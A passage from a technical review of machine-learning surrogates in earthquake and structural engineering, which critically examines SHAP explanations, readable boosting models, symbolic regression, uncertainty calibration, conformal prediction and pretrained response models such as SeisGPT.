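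Shabbir compared the resulting heat maps with the damage that finite-element analysis predicted for the same specimens. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, was 0.65. Shabbir calls this moderate agreement and cautions that it does not establish causes. A score of 0.65 is hard to judge without a baseline. For example, two images of unrelated random pixels, evenly spread between black and white, have a cosine similarity of 0.75 when compared pixel by pixel. Shabbir appears to have compared features extracted by a network instead, for which the chance level would be different. Comparing each heat map with the damage map of another specimen would measure that chance level.

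For response histories, elastic structures offer a better test because the right answer is known. The displacement of a single mass at time t is

x(t) = −(Δt/ω_d) · Σ e^(−ζ·ω·(t − tᵢ)) · sin(ω_d·(t − tᵢ)) · a_g(tᵢ),

where the sum covers all earlier time steps, ω is 2π divided by the natural period, ζ is the damping ratio and ω_d = ω·√(1 − ζ²). The factor in front of each ground acceleration is exactly its influence. A correct saliency map for the peak displacement is therefore a wave that runs backwards from the peak at the natural period and, with 5% damping, shrinks by about 27% per cycle. A surrogate whose map looks different has not learned resonance properly, or the saliency method is misleading. Once the structure yields, there is no fixed pattern to compare with.

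### A correct explanation of a wrong model

SHAP credits describe the model, so they can be accurate even when the model is wrong about the structure. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example from ground failure. Lateral spreading happens when shaking liquefies wet soil and the ground slides towards a river or another free face. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 42% of which spread. The inputs are groundwater depth, distance to the free face, slope and peak ground acceleration.

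Kumar trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and it classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly. Kumar then wrote four physical rules, including that the model should not predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep and that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. Decision trees divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions with a constant output in each, so a logic solver can either prove that a rule always holds or find a case that breaks it, and it found violations of all four rules.

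In one such case, the groundwater was 5.65 metres deep and the model predicted a 91% chance of spreading. SHAP gave these credits, in log-odds:

| Input | Credit |
| --- | --- |
| Distance to free face | +1.67 |
| Peak ground acceleration | +0.61 |
| Slope | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | −0.12 |

An engineer reading this list would see a steep site with strong shaking and find the prediction reasonable. Deep groundwater should have outweighed everything else, but it comes last, and nothing in the list shows that it received far too little credit.

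Kumar chose the 5-metre limit for Christchurch and does not present it as a physical law, so this prediction is not necessarily wrong because it breaks the limit. The rule about shaking has a firmer basis, and the model broke it at one site, where raising the peak acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the log-odds by 0.15. An earlier team had used SHAP and noticed that strong shaking sometimes got negative credits. SHAP can therefore reveal a fault, but a model may still have faults when its credits look sensible.

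### Inputs that rise and fall together

Suppose a model receives peak ground velocity and Housner intensity, two measures of shaking that nearly always rise and fall together, but uses only velocity to predict drift. If the software fills in a missing velocity with values from the whole dataset, velocity gets all the credit. If it uses only velocities that fit the known Housner intensity, each input gets half the credit, because either one is enough to determine the prediction. The first method shows which inputs the model's formula uses, while the second also gives credit to inputs that carry the same information.

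This matters in a study by Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues, who trained a neural network on simulations of 720 highway bridges to predict peak column drift from five properties of the bridge and seven measures of shaking. The average error on test bridges was about 24%, and below 10% for drifts above 1%. Spectral acceleration, averaged over a range of periods, got the largest SHAP credits, and they concluded that it would be a good measure for future studies of such bridges. It may well be, but all seven measures come from the same records, so the others may have ranked lower only because they shared credit. Training the network with one measure of shaking at a time would be a more direct test.

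The researchers also tried permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the bridges and measures how much accuracy falls. Both methods gave the same three most important and three least important inputs, but permutation importance ranked the number of spans above peak ground displacement, while SHAP ranked it below.

Filling gaps with values from the whole dataset can also create impossible structures. Another of their datasets contains 621 steel frames of 1 to 20 storeys, so this approach might combine the height of a 20-storey frame with the weight of a single-storey one. The researchers analysed these frames with accumulated local effects, which average the effect of small changes among similar buildings and so mostly avoid such combinations.

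*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a broader comparison, turned each method's explanations into a simple predictor and scored its predictions. Two SHAP variants that handle missing inputs differently scored only 0.0004 apart, a difference well within chance. However, a score for the whole predictor could hide large differences in the credit each input gets in a particular case.

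Changing the model can also change the credit each input receives. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same method, SHAP, to different types of model whose predictions agreed, and found that the credits could still differ. A claim that axial load matters more than reinforcement may therefore depend on which type of model the researcher trained.

### When SHAP and LIME disagree

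Naser (2025), in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, trained a random forest on 140 fire tests of reinforced-concrete columns and looked for columns where SHAP and LIME disagreed on whether a property increased or reduced fire resistance. The two methods disagreed in this way on some properties of a 330-millimetre-wide column of high-strength concrete. Because Naser searched for disagreement, the example doesn't show how often it occurs.

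SHAP and LIME can give opposite signs and both be right. The bending strength of a concrete column rises with axial load up to a point and then falls. Suppose a model has learned this curve, its average prediction is 400 kN·m, and it predicts 450 kN·m for a column already on the falling side. SHAP compares the column with the average and assigns axial load +50 kN·m. LIME estimates the slope from small changes around the column, and that slope is negative. An engineer who wants to add a storey needs the slope and would be badly misled by the SHAP value.

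*XALIGN* (2026) compared two versions of SHAP with LIME on German credit records and found that the methods sometimes differed in the direction or size of an effect. It recommends examining such cases more closely before acting on a prediction. When the methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but the relationship they show may still be false.

### Agreeing with the textbook afterwards

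Many papers support their explanations by noting that the credits agree with mechanics. This is weak evidence if the researchers choose the mechanical explanation after seeing the credits. For a column predicted to survive 240 minutes of fire, Naser lists high-strength steel among the reasons, although the steel's yield strength of 400 megapascals was below the average of 467 for similar columns. But for the column on which SHAP and LIME disagreed, Naser calls a benefit from higher yield strength unrealistic.

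In the bridge study, column diameter had little effect on predicted drift. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues attribute this to thicker columns adding both mass and stiffness. But in their bridges mass grows with the square of the diameter and stiffness with the fourth power, so going from the thinnest column (1.4 metres) to the thickest (2.5 metres) shortens the natural period by 44%, a substantial change.

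Another explanation is that the bridges are so flexible that the deck stays almost still while the ground moves beneath it. The columns then follow the ground's displacement whatever their diameter. This would also explain why the network predicts smaller drift ratios for taller columns. The SHAP credits fit both explanations, so the researchers would need further simulations with short, stiff columns to tell them apart.

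Researchers can avoid much of this problem by writing down the expected direction of each effect before calculating any credits. Kumar's rules do this and also specify what would count as a failure.

### Models made of curves

An explainable boosting machine is a readable model that adds up one curve for each input and, optionally, a heat map for some pairs of inputs:

y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

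Here f₀ is the average prediction. The training program cycles through the inputs up to thousands of times, fitting a very small decision tree to one input at a time and correcting a little of the remaining error at each step. Adding up all the trees for one input gives a stepped curve. To explain a prediction, an engineer reads one value from each curve and heat map. These values and f₀ add up to exactly the prediction.

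Deger, Kaya and Wallace (2023), in *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls Using Explainable Boosting Machine*, used this method to predict how far a poorly detailed concrete wall can move before it fails. They had 286 laboratory tests, with 12 inputs describing each wall. They trained each model on 90% of the walls, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for ten random splits. Their main score was

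R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Model | Type | Mean R² | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost | Black box | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Gradient boosting | Black box | 0.79 | 0.32 |
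| Single decision tree | Readable | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Linear regression | Readable | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Deger and colleagues conclude that making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. That holds for R² but not for the relative error, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values. They print the relative errors as percentages, but an error of 0.41% is impossible with an R² of 0.83, so the figures are almost certainly fractions. That would make the readable model's error about 41%, compared with 28% for the random forest.

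The R² of 0.92 in their summary is for a simpler model with four inputs: wall thickness, axial load, maximum shear force, and a ratio that measures the wall's slenderness. They chose this model for its high R², and each test set contains only about 29 walls, so 0.83 is the safer estimate of its accuracy on new walls.

In the learned curves, displacement at failure rises almost linearly with thickness and slenderness and falls almost linearly with axial load. The effect of shear force is much more irregular. The thickness curve also jumps at 100 and 200 millimetres, probably because 64 specimens were exactly 100 millimetres thick and 44 were exactly 200. An engineer can see these jumps in the curve and trace them to the choice of specimens.

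The predicted displacement generally rises with wall thickness. Deger and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of thin walls to lose concrete and buckle sideways. But thickness may also partly reflect specimen size, since the four-input model does not include height. A half-size copy of a wall has half the thickness and, at the same drift, half the displacement. Retraining the model to predict drift instead of absolute displacement would help separate the two effects.

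The researchers also compared the model with ASCE 41, the American standard for existing buildings, which assigns these walls a drift capacity of 1% or 2% depending on axial load. The ratio of predicted to actual capacity averaged 1.06 for the model and 6.42 for the standard. A ratio of 6.42 would mean the standard dangerously overestimates capacity, but the figure looks doubtful because it implies that typical walls failed at a drift of about 0.3%. At that drift, the model's average displacement of 35.5, presumably in millimetres, would require walls more than 10 metres tall, far bigger than most laboratory specimens.

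### Editing a curve

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an explainable boosting machine on the Christchurch sites. It classified 80% of the test sites correctly, compared with 84% for XGBoost. Its groundwater curve was obviously wrong in one respect, as it lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and just two of them had spread.

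The researchers replaced the implausible parts of the curves with ones that follow the expected trend, which reduced accuracy by 4 to 5%. They suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, kept the shallow sites from moving. If so, the original curve matched a real pattern in Christchurch but linked it to the wrong cause. The edited model is less accurate there but would probably be safer to use in another city.

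A reader who can see each curve may still miss faults in the sum. Kumar's version of the model had 4,043 steps in its curves and still more pieces in its heat maps, and it violated all four physical rules. The solver found 272 places where the shaking curve went down. Forcing all four curves to follow the expected direction, as monotone networks do, made the model satisfy three of the rules but lowered its accuracy to 67.2%. Always predicting "no spreading" would be about 58% accurate.

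### Searching for a design equation

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. A common version starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit best, and makes new ones by changing or recombining their parts. After many rounds, the resulting formula can be short enough to print in a design guide.

Naser reports one such formula for the strength P of circular steel tubes filled with concrete, based on more than 1,200 tests:

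P = 0.00439·D·t·f_y + 0.000727·D²·f_c + 0.000727·t·D² − 0.0000138·D·L·f_c − 0.000000371·D·t·L·f_y

The tube has diameter D, thickness t and length L in millimetres, f_y and f_c are the strengths of steel and concrete in megapascals, and P is in kilonewtons. Much of the formula is familiar, although Naser says that it offers no physical interpretation. Adding the strengths of a thin tube and a solid core gives roughly 0.00314·D·t·f_y + 0.000785·D²·f_c. The search found the same two terms, with the steel coefficient 40% higher and the concrete coefficient 7% lower. A higher steel coefficient makes sense because the tube also squeezes the concrete and makes it stronger. The last two terms reduce the predicted strength of longer columns, as buckling would. Only the term t·D² has no obvious meaning, since it contains no material strength.

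Naser also writes that the formula outperforms the American, European and Australian design rules, but the average errors in the same paper support this only for the American rule. The average error is 232 kN for the new formula, 494 kN for the American rule, 194 kN for Eurocode 4 and 203 kN for the Australian rule.

Readers can check a printed formula with a calculator. Naser gives concrete strength as 13.64/1.36^w, where w is the water-cement ratio, and reports an R² of 0.926. At ratios of 0.4 and 0.7, this formula yields about 12 and 11 megapascals. These values are far too low for ordinary structural concrete and hardly differ, so the printed formula cannot be the one that produced that R².

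A short formula can still be obscure. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues evolved an equation for the shear strength of deep concrete beams from 15 tests, building on equations already fitted to slender beams. With 9 or 15 deep beams to learn from, this worked better than starting from scratch, while with only 6 the slender-beam equation was best left alone. They say experts can readily understand the result, but one of its factors is

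b + f_c·(b_w − 5) − h,

where b and b_w are the widths of the beam's flange and web and h is its depth. The researchers took logarithms of the data first, so the symbols apparently stand for logarithms. Anyone can evaluate this expression, but no theory of shear suggests why it should take that form.

*Domain-Informed Genetic Superposition Programming* (2025) tries to prevent such mixtures for beams reinforced with steel fibres. It sorts the inputs into groups, such as fibres, concrete and geometry, and models each group's contribution separately, so an engineer can at least see which part of the formula represents which mechanism.

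The table compares readable models with the alternatives tested on the same problem.

| Problem | Readable model | Best black box | Code formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement capacity of walls (Deger and colleagues) | R² 0.83 | R² 0.83 | Apparently much worse, but the figure is doubtful |
| Lateral spreading (Hsiao and colleagues) | 80% correct | 84% correct | Not compared |
| Concrete strength at various ages (Naser) | R² 0.75 | R² 0.95 | Not compared |
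| Strength of concrete-filled tubes (Naser) | Average error 232 kN | Not compared | 194 to 494 kN |

### Rudin's argument and its limits

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 article whose title begins *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. Rudin also disputed that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful quantities. A readable model can also help expose faults in the data, and correcting them may improve accuracy.

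The wall and groundwater curves support the last point, since both revealed oddities in the data. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The readable model matched the best black box on R² for walls, fell slightly behind for lateral spreading, and did much worse for concrete strength. For concrete, though, Naser ran the symbolic regression software with its default settings, and a more careful search might have found a better formula.

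Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues defend post-hoc methods by arguing that complex patterns often call for a flexible model. Full response histories are probably the clearest example. For an elastic structure, the response formula given earlier is already an additive model, with a straight line for the acceleration at each moment, so it is completely readable. Once the structure yields, though, the effect of one pulse depends on the damage that earlier pulses have done. An additive model of the 4,096 accelerations in Ishikawa and colleagues' records would need heat maps for up to 8.4 million pairs of moments, for every storey and every time step it predicts. Even these might not be enough, because yielding can depend on more than two pulses at once.

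However, engineers do not always need the full response history. Fragility curves depend mainly on peak drift, which a readable model could predict from a few properties of the building and the shaking. Where the history does matter, symbolic regression could find a formula for the restoring force of one storey, and an ordinary time-history analysis could compute the building's response from it. An engineer could plot the formula's hysteresis loop and compare it with laboratory tests before simulating an earthquake.

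## Stating uncertainty and recognising unfamiliar cases

An engineer can't easily use a predicted drift of 1.7% without knowing how far off it might be. If the true drift is almost certainly between 1.6 and 1.8%, the building meets a 2% limit. If it could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5%, the engineer needs a better analysis. Researchers have to estimate this range separately, because neither a readable formula nor a physics loss supplies it, and then check that it contains the true drift as often as claimed.

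### Where the uncertainty comes from

Drift varies between earthquakes of the same nominal strength, and no amount of research will remove that variation. Engineers also never know a building's mass, stiffness and strength exactly, though better measurements can reduce this uncertainty. The surrogate adds its own errors, which more training data or a better network can reduce.

Sapkota, Li and Li (2026), in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, separate the uncertainty due to earthquakes and structural properties from the neural network's own uncertainty. Their network takes the ground motion and the structure's uncertain properties as inputs. For a six-storey building, they simulated 1,000 pairs of earthquake and structure, varying the floor weight from 0.5 to 1.5 times its average and the stiffness left after yielding from 5 to 15%. Running the trained network on many such pairs shows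 how much its predictions vary with the earthquake and the properties. The network's own uncertainty is estimated by varying the network while keeping the pair fixed.

Sensors can narrow the uncertainty about an existing building. *Finite element model updating of building structures under seismic excitation* (2026) estimated storey stiffness from experimental data, and the estimates became substantially narrower when more floors had instruments. The study then predicted the response to the Kobe record at 10% of its strength. This is a fair test of stiffness but gives little information about when the building would yield.

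Many papers sort uncertainty into "aleatoric", which is irreducible, and "epistemic", which comes from lack of knowledge, but some also label reducible uncertainty "aleatoric". Sapkota and colleagues count uncertain building properties as aleatoric, although measurements can reduce that uncertainty. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) also uses "aleatoric" for errors caused by the limited form of the network, which a better network would reduce.

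If researchers check a surrogate's intervals only against a finite-element model, the intervals leave out that model's error, so the real building's response may fall outside them.

### Many networks instead of one

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, though many other sets would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network gives each possible set of weights w a probability, using Bayes' rule:

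p(w | data) = p(data | w)·p(w) / p(data)

Here p(w) is the probability of a set of weights w before training, and p(data | w) measures how well those weights explain the examples. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights from p(w | data), runs the network with each, and measures the spread of the answers. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks. The review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) notes that Bayesian neural networks typically have even worse computational problems than other Bayesian methods, because modern networks have so many weights.

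Monte Carlo dropout approximates a network's uncertainty with little computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and the Monte Carlo version also does this during prediction. Sapkota and colleagues use a dropout rate of 20% in the last layer and run each earthquake through 100 random versions of the network. In each version, the same neurons have to stay off for the whole record, because choosing new ones at every time step would weaken the signal.

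A deep ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights and train separately, which takes longer than training a single network. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a dropout network for a car's bumper beam trained in about 2.6 hours, while the ten members of an ensemble took about an hour each on a faster processor.

Each network can also output its own standard deviation σⱼ along with its prediction μⱼ. The total variance is then

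σ² = average of σⱼ² + average of (μⱼ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average prediction. Suppose three networks predict drifts of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.1%. The first term is 0.01 and the second about 0.027, so the combined standard deviation is about 0.19%. Most of it comes from disagreement between the networks.

(A network can also return the two ends of an interval directly. Shabbir, Umair and colleagues, in *Estimation of Prediction Intervals for Performance Assessment of Building Using Machine Learning*, did this for seismic assessment.)

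Networks can make similar predictions and all be wrong. Suppose five networks are trained only on mild earthquakes, in which drift grows in proportion to the shaking. All five will probably learn the same straight line and extend it to strong shaking. Once the building yields, drift no longer follows that line, but the five predictions remain close together, so the stated uncertainty stays small.

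### Do the intervals contain the truth?

The basic check on a stated interval is its coverage, the share of test cases in which the true value lies inside it. A 95% interval should cover about 95% of cases. Width matters too, because an interval from 0 to 100% drift would always contain the true value but would be useless. Sapkota and colleagues plot 95% bands around their seismic predictions but do not report the coverage.

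Lee and Lee (2026), in *Spatially-Adaptive Calibration for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Response Prediction*, measured how often the true values fell inside the predicted intervals. They simulated 12 concrete frames of three to seven storeys in 200 artificial earthquakes and trained a graph network to predict the largest displacement of each joint. With Monte Carlo dropout, the 95% intervals contained only 46.6% of the true values, and the 99% intervals contained only 58.3%.

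They then multiplied the stated uncertainty by a single factor, chosen using 480 analyses held out of training. Coverage on another 480 rose to 94.9%. They describe the intervals as about 2.1 times as wide as before, but the average stated standard deviation rose from 0.027 to 0.119, a factor of 4.4. The larger factor fits the coverage figures better.

| Test | Coverage of 95% intervals before rescaling | After rescaling |
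| --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete frames, all shaking (Lee and Lee) | 46.6% | 94.9% |
| Concrete frames, below 0.15 g | Not given | 99.4% |
| Concrete frames, 0.15 to 0.30 g | Not given | 95.5% |
| Concrete frames, above 0.30 g | Not given | 90.8% |

So although the overall figure is good, the intervals are too wide in weak shaking and too narrow in strong shaking, where errors matter most. The right factor also varied with height, from largest for the second and third floors to smallest for the fixed joints at the base, which should hardly need a prediction. Using a separate factor for each group of floors cut the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 3.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

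If misses fall evenly on both sides of the original intervals, the true displacement exceeds the upper end in about 27% of cases, more than ten times the 2.5% that an engineer would expect. Lee and Lee write that safety assessments based on these intervals would be unconservative in over half of cases, but this overstates the danger because the true value can also fall below the interval.

The test was also fairly easy, because the frames stayed elastic and the same 12 frames appeared in training, calibration and testing. The intervals are for displacement, while the safety limits Lee and Lee discuss are for storey drift. The uncertainty of a drift also depends on whether errors on neighbouring floors tend to go in the same direction.

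Similar overconfidence occurs with methods other than dropout and in applications other than buildings. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of surrogates for computer-aided engineering, the 95% intervals of a deep ensemble contained the true value 68.1% of the time. Rescaling the intervals using 100 separate shapes raised this to 95.4% for new shapes of the same type.

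### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, the engineer

1. sets aside N cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set;
2. calculates the size of the surrogate's error in each, Rᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|;
3. sorts these errors from smallest to largest;
4. takes the k-th smallest error as q, where k = ⌈(N + 1)·(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up;
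5. states the interval ŷ − q to ŷ + q for each new case.

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05. With 39 calibration cases, k is 38, so q is the second-largest error. If that error is 0.3% drift, a prediction of 1.7% becomes an interval from 1.4% to 2.0%.

*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) explains the guarantee with an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 95%. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the intervals are wide if the surrogate is inaccurate.

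But the formula needs at least 19 calibration cases to give a finite interval with a 95% guarantee. With 18, k is 19 and there is no nineteenth error to choose, so the only interval with that guarantee is infinitely wide. Most instrumented buildings have recorded fewer than 19 earthquakes, and recordings used for training do not count as calibration cases.

Even 19 cases give rather weak assurance. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. With 19 cases, q is the largest error among them. There is a 0.9¹⁹ chance, or about 13.5%, that all 19 fall in the lowest 90% of possible errors, in which case the interval covers less than 90% of future cases. The paper proposes a modified rule that controls this risk for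 the particular calibration set the engineer has.

Errors at neighbouring time steps of a response history are nearly the same, so the 4,096 time steps of one record are not 4,096 independent cases. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) therefore treats each whole input function with its response as one unit. The resulting guarantee is for coverage averaged over the points of a new response, so an interval with 95% coverage could still miss 2.5 seconds of a 50-second record, possibly including the peak. An engineer who needs the peak drift should calibrate on errors in the peak.

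Good average coverage can also hide very poor coverage on a single case. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025), conformal calibration brought average coverage close to 95% for a metal part that deforms permanently. But for one test sample, coverage was 53% and the prediction error was 28.5%. The interval was too narrow near a neck, where the metal thins before breaking, which is the most dangerous place. Calibrating strong shaking separately would help with the equivalent problem in buildings, but this would require at least 19 calibration cases of strong shaking.

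### When the next earthquake is different

The rank argument fails if the next earthquake is unlike the earlier ones. Suppose a building has stayed elastic in 19 recorded earthquakes and the surrogate's largest error was 0.02% drift. The conformal interval for a major earthquake would also be ±0.02%, although the surrogate has never predicted this building's behaviour after yielding.

Deliberate selection can also break the guarantee. Ishikawa and colleagues generated mostly weak ground motions, so they chose a training set that covered both weak and strong shaking. The validation set they chose included far fewer strong motions, so calibrating on it would mostly measure errors in weak shaking. A calibration set balanced between weak and strong motions would instead greatly overrepresent strong shaking relative to the site. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy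 in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) uses this kind of selection and therefore reports coverage without claiming a formal guarantee.

Statisticians can correct for a known difference between the calibration cases and new cases by giving some calibration cases more weight than others, but this does not help if the calibration set contains no strong earthquakes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An engineer would therefore like a warning when an input lies outside the training range. The simplest check compares each property of the input with its minimum and maximum in the training data, but this misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how properties vary together:

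d² = (z − m)ᵀ·S⁻¹·(z − m)

Here z lists the properties of the new input, m contains their averages in the training data, and S is their covariance matrix. Suppose the training records have a correlation of 0.8 between peak acceleration and duration. A record that is two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1, which is not unusual. A record with equally high acceleration but a duration two standard deviations below average has a distance of 6.3. This second record is the short, violent pulse from a nearby fault that a network relying on duration would misjudge.

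Engineers can also measure unfamiliarity by the distance from an input to the nearest training examples, using either the original properties or the values inside the network. Another option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. It usually rebuilds inputs badly when they are unlike its training data. Disagreement within an ensemble can also be used, but it has the weakness already described.

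Researchers test a detector by leaving a whole family of cases, such as near-fault records or frames taller than seven storeys, out of training and then mixing them with familiar cases in the test set. A common score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

That score can look good even when using the detector takes a lot of work. If 100 of 10,000 ground motions are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and raises false alarms for 5% of the rest flags 585 motions, of which only 90 are unfamiliar. It also misses the other ten unfamiliar motions.

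Engineers care more about large errors than about unfamiliarity, so a better test would measure how much the worst peak errors shrink when the flagged cases are removed. The test should also use new kinds of structure. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, the ranking of the uncertainty methods changed on different shapes, so the method that does best on familiar cases may be the wrong choice for unfamiliar ones. Lee and Lee could run a similar test by leaving out entire frames.

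A detector cannot react to anything missing from its inputs. If a surrogate takes in only the ground motion, and corrosion has weakened the building's columns since the engineer made the model, the detector will not flag an earthquake that resembles those in the training data.

### What model error does to a safety estimate

In the earlier fragility example, consistent underestimates of drift lowered the calculated probability of damage, while errors on both sides raised it slightly. The two can also occur together. In the same lognormal formula

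P = Φ( ln(s/θ) / β ),

let the shaking s be 0.40 g, the median θ 0.60 g and the spread β 0.40. Then ln(0.40/0.60) is −0.405, dividing by 0.40 gives −1.01, and the probability of damage is about 15.5%.

If the surrogate underestimates every peak drift by about 11%, θ rises by 12% to 0.672 g, again assuming that drift grows in proportion to shaking. The calculated probability of damage then falls to 9.7%, so the engineer would expect 97 of 1,000 such buildings to be damaged instead of 155.

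If the surrogate is instead right on average but its errors add an independent spread of 0.20, the spreads combine as

β = √(0.40² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.45,

and the probability rises to about 18%.

| Curve | θ | β | Probability of damage at 0.40 g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.60 g | 0.40 | 15.5% |
| θ too high by 12% | 0.672 g | 0.40 | 9.7% |
| Unbiased, with model error added | 0.60 g | 0.45 | 18.2% |
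| θ too high by 12%, with model error added | 0.672 g | 0.45 | 12.3% |

Widening a biased curve does not make up for its bias, since the 12.3% in the last row is still below the correct value. A wider curve is also not always more cautious, because above the median it lowers the probability of damage, from 84.5% to 81.8% at 0.90 g. Engineers therefore need to measure the surrogate's bias against full simulations and correct it before they add any spread.

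### Screening first, then full simulation

A cautious engineer can run the surrogate on every case and run full simulations only where an error in its answer could affect the conclusion. Suppose the drift limit is 2% and the surrogate's errors have a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.20. A 95% interval then extends from the prediction divided by 1.48 to the prediction multiplied by 1.48. This interval includes the limit for any prediction between about 1.35% and 2.96%, so the engineer simulates those cases in full, along with every case that the detector flags.

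This depends on the stated uncertainty being right. If it were too small by a factor of three, as Lee and Lee's dropout intervals roughly were, the band would shrink to about 1.76–2.28%. A building with a predicted drift of 1.7% would then pass without a check, although its true drift could plausibly be 2.5%.

The engineer should also simulate a random sample of the cases that the surrogate considers safe. This can expose a general bias but is weak evidence about rare failures. If 100 random checks find no failures, the true failure rate among the unchecked cases could still be 3%, which would mean 270 missed failures in 9,000 unchecked cases.

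The evidence for choosing simulations near a limit comes mostly from active learning, in which the surrogate's current predictions determine which case to simulate next. A common rule picks the case whose predicted distance from the limit is smallest relative to the estimated uncertainty of that prediction. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) notes that simple rules like this often perform about as well as more computationally demanding ones that estimate how each simulation would change the surrogate.

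*A surrogate-based approach to accelerate the design and build phases* (2025) tested active learning on reinforced-concrete bridges with Kriging, which interpolates between simulated cases and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Active learning reached an error of 0.68% with 24 simulations, while ordinary Kriging used 90 for only a modest reduction in error. But improving accuracy near the limit may reduce it elsewhere, as the title of *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* suggests for a related way of selecting cases.

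Full simulations can also correct an average taken over many cheap runs. Baillie, Kerleguer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo estimation of floor response spectra*, did this for a reactor building at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in Japan. They wanted the average peak acceleration that equipment on each floor would experience. Their estimate is

average of full runs + c·(average of all cheap runs − average of cheap runs for the same earthquakes as the full runs),

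where c is a constant chosen to reduce the variance. Suppose ten full runs average 2.2 g, and the cheap model gives 2.0 g for those ten earthquakes but 1.7 g for all 1,000. The ten were evidently stronger than usual, so with c = 1 the estimate drops to 1.9 g. If the cheap model were wrong by a constant amount, the error would cancel.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two models. With N full and M cheap runs, the best choice of c multiplies the variance by

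1 − ρ²·(1 − N/M).

For 10 full runs, 1,000 fast ones and a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.2, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 50 full runs alone. Baillie and colleagues checked their estimates against 1,000 full simulations. A single mass on an elastic spring worked nearly as well as a more detailed fast model, except in the basement, where the building hardly amplifies the shaking. When the ten earthquakes were unrepresentative, the method sometimes corrected for them poorly.

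Baillie and colleagues used fast mechanical models and a building that stayed elastic, but a neural network could replace the fast model in the same formula. The full simulations have to be a random sample, so an engineer cannot simply reuse those chosen because they were near the limit. A direct test of the whole procedure would be to simulate every case in full for a building that yields, as Baillie and colleagues did for their elastic building, and count the damaging cases that the screening would have missed.

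## Large pretrained models for many buildings

Most surrogates work for only one building, so engineers screening 10,000 buildings in a city would need 10,000 sets of simulations and 10,000 trained networks. *Transfer learning-enhanced surrogate model*, a paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology on predicting each storey's response, notes that data-driven methods commonly fail to generalise from one structure to another. Researchers hope to overcome this with a pretrained model, trained once on a wide variety of buildings. An engineer then supplies a new building's properties and the ground motion, and the model predicts the response without further training.

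The leading example is SeisGPT, the model by Meng, Zhou and colleagues that takes mass and stiffness as inputs. *SeisGPT* (2024) presented a first version, and *A Physics-Informed Foundation Model for Rapid High-Fidelity Structural Response Prediction* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) presented a heavily revised one. The journal also released the peer-review file, which contains the reports of three anonymous reviewers and the replies to them.

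A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. One reviewer thought the term was too strong for SeisGPT because it invites comparison with systems such as GPT. SeisGPT's developers kept the term but limited their claim to multistorey buildings with distinct floors.

### 270,000 invented buildings

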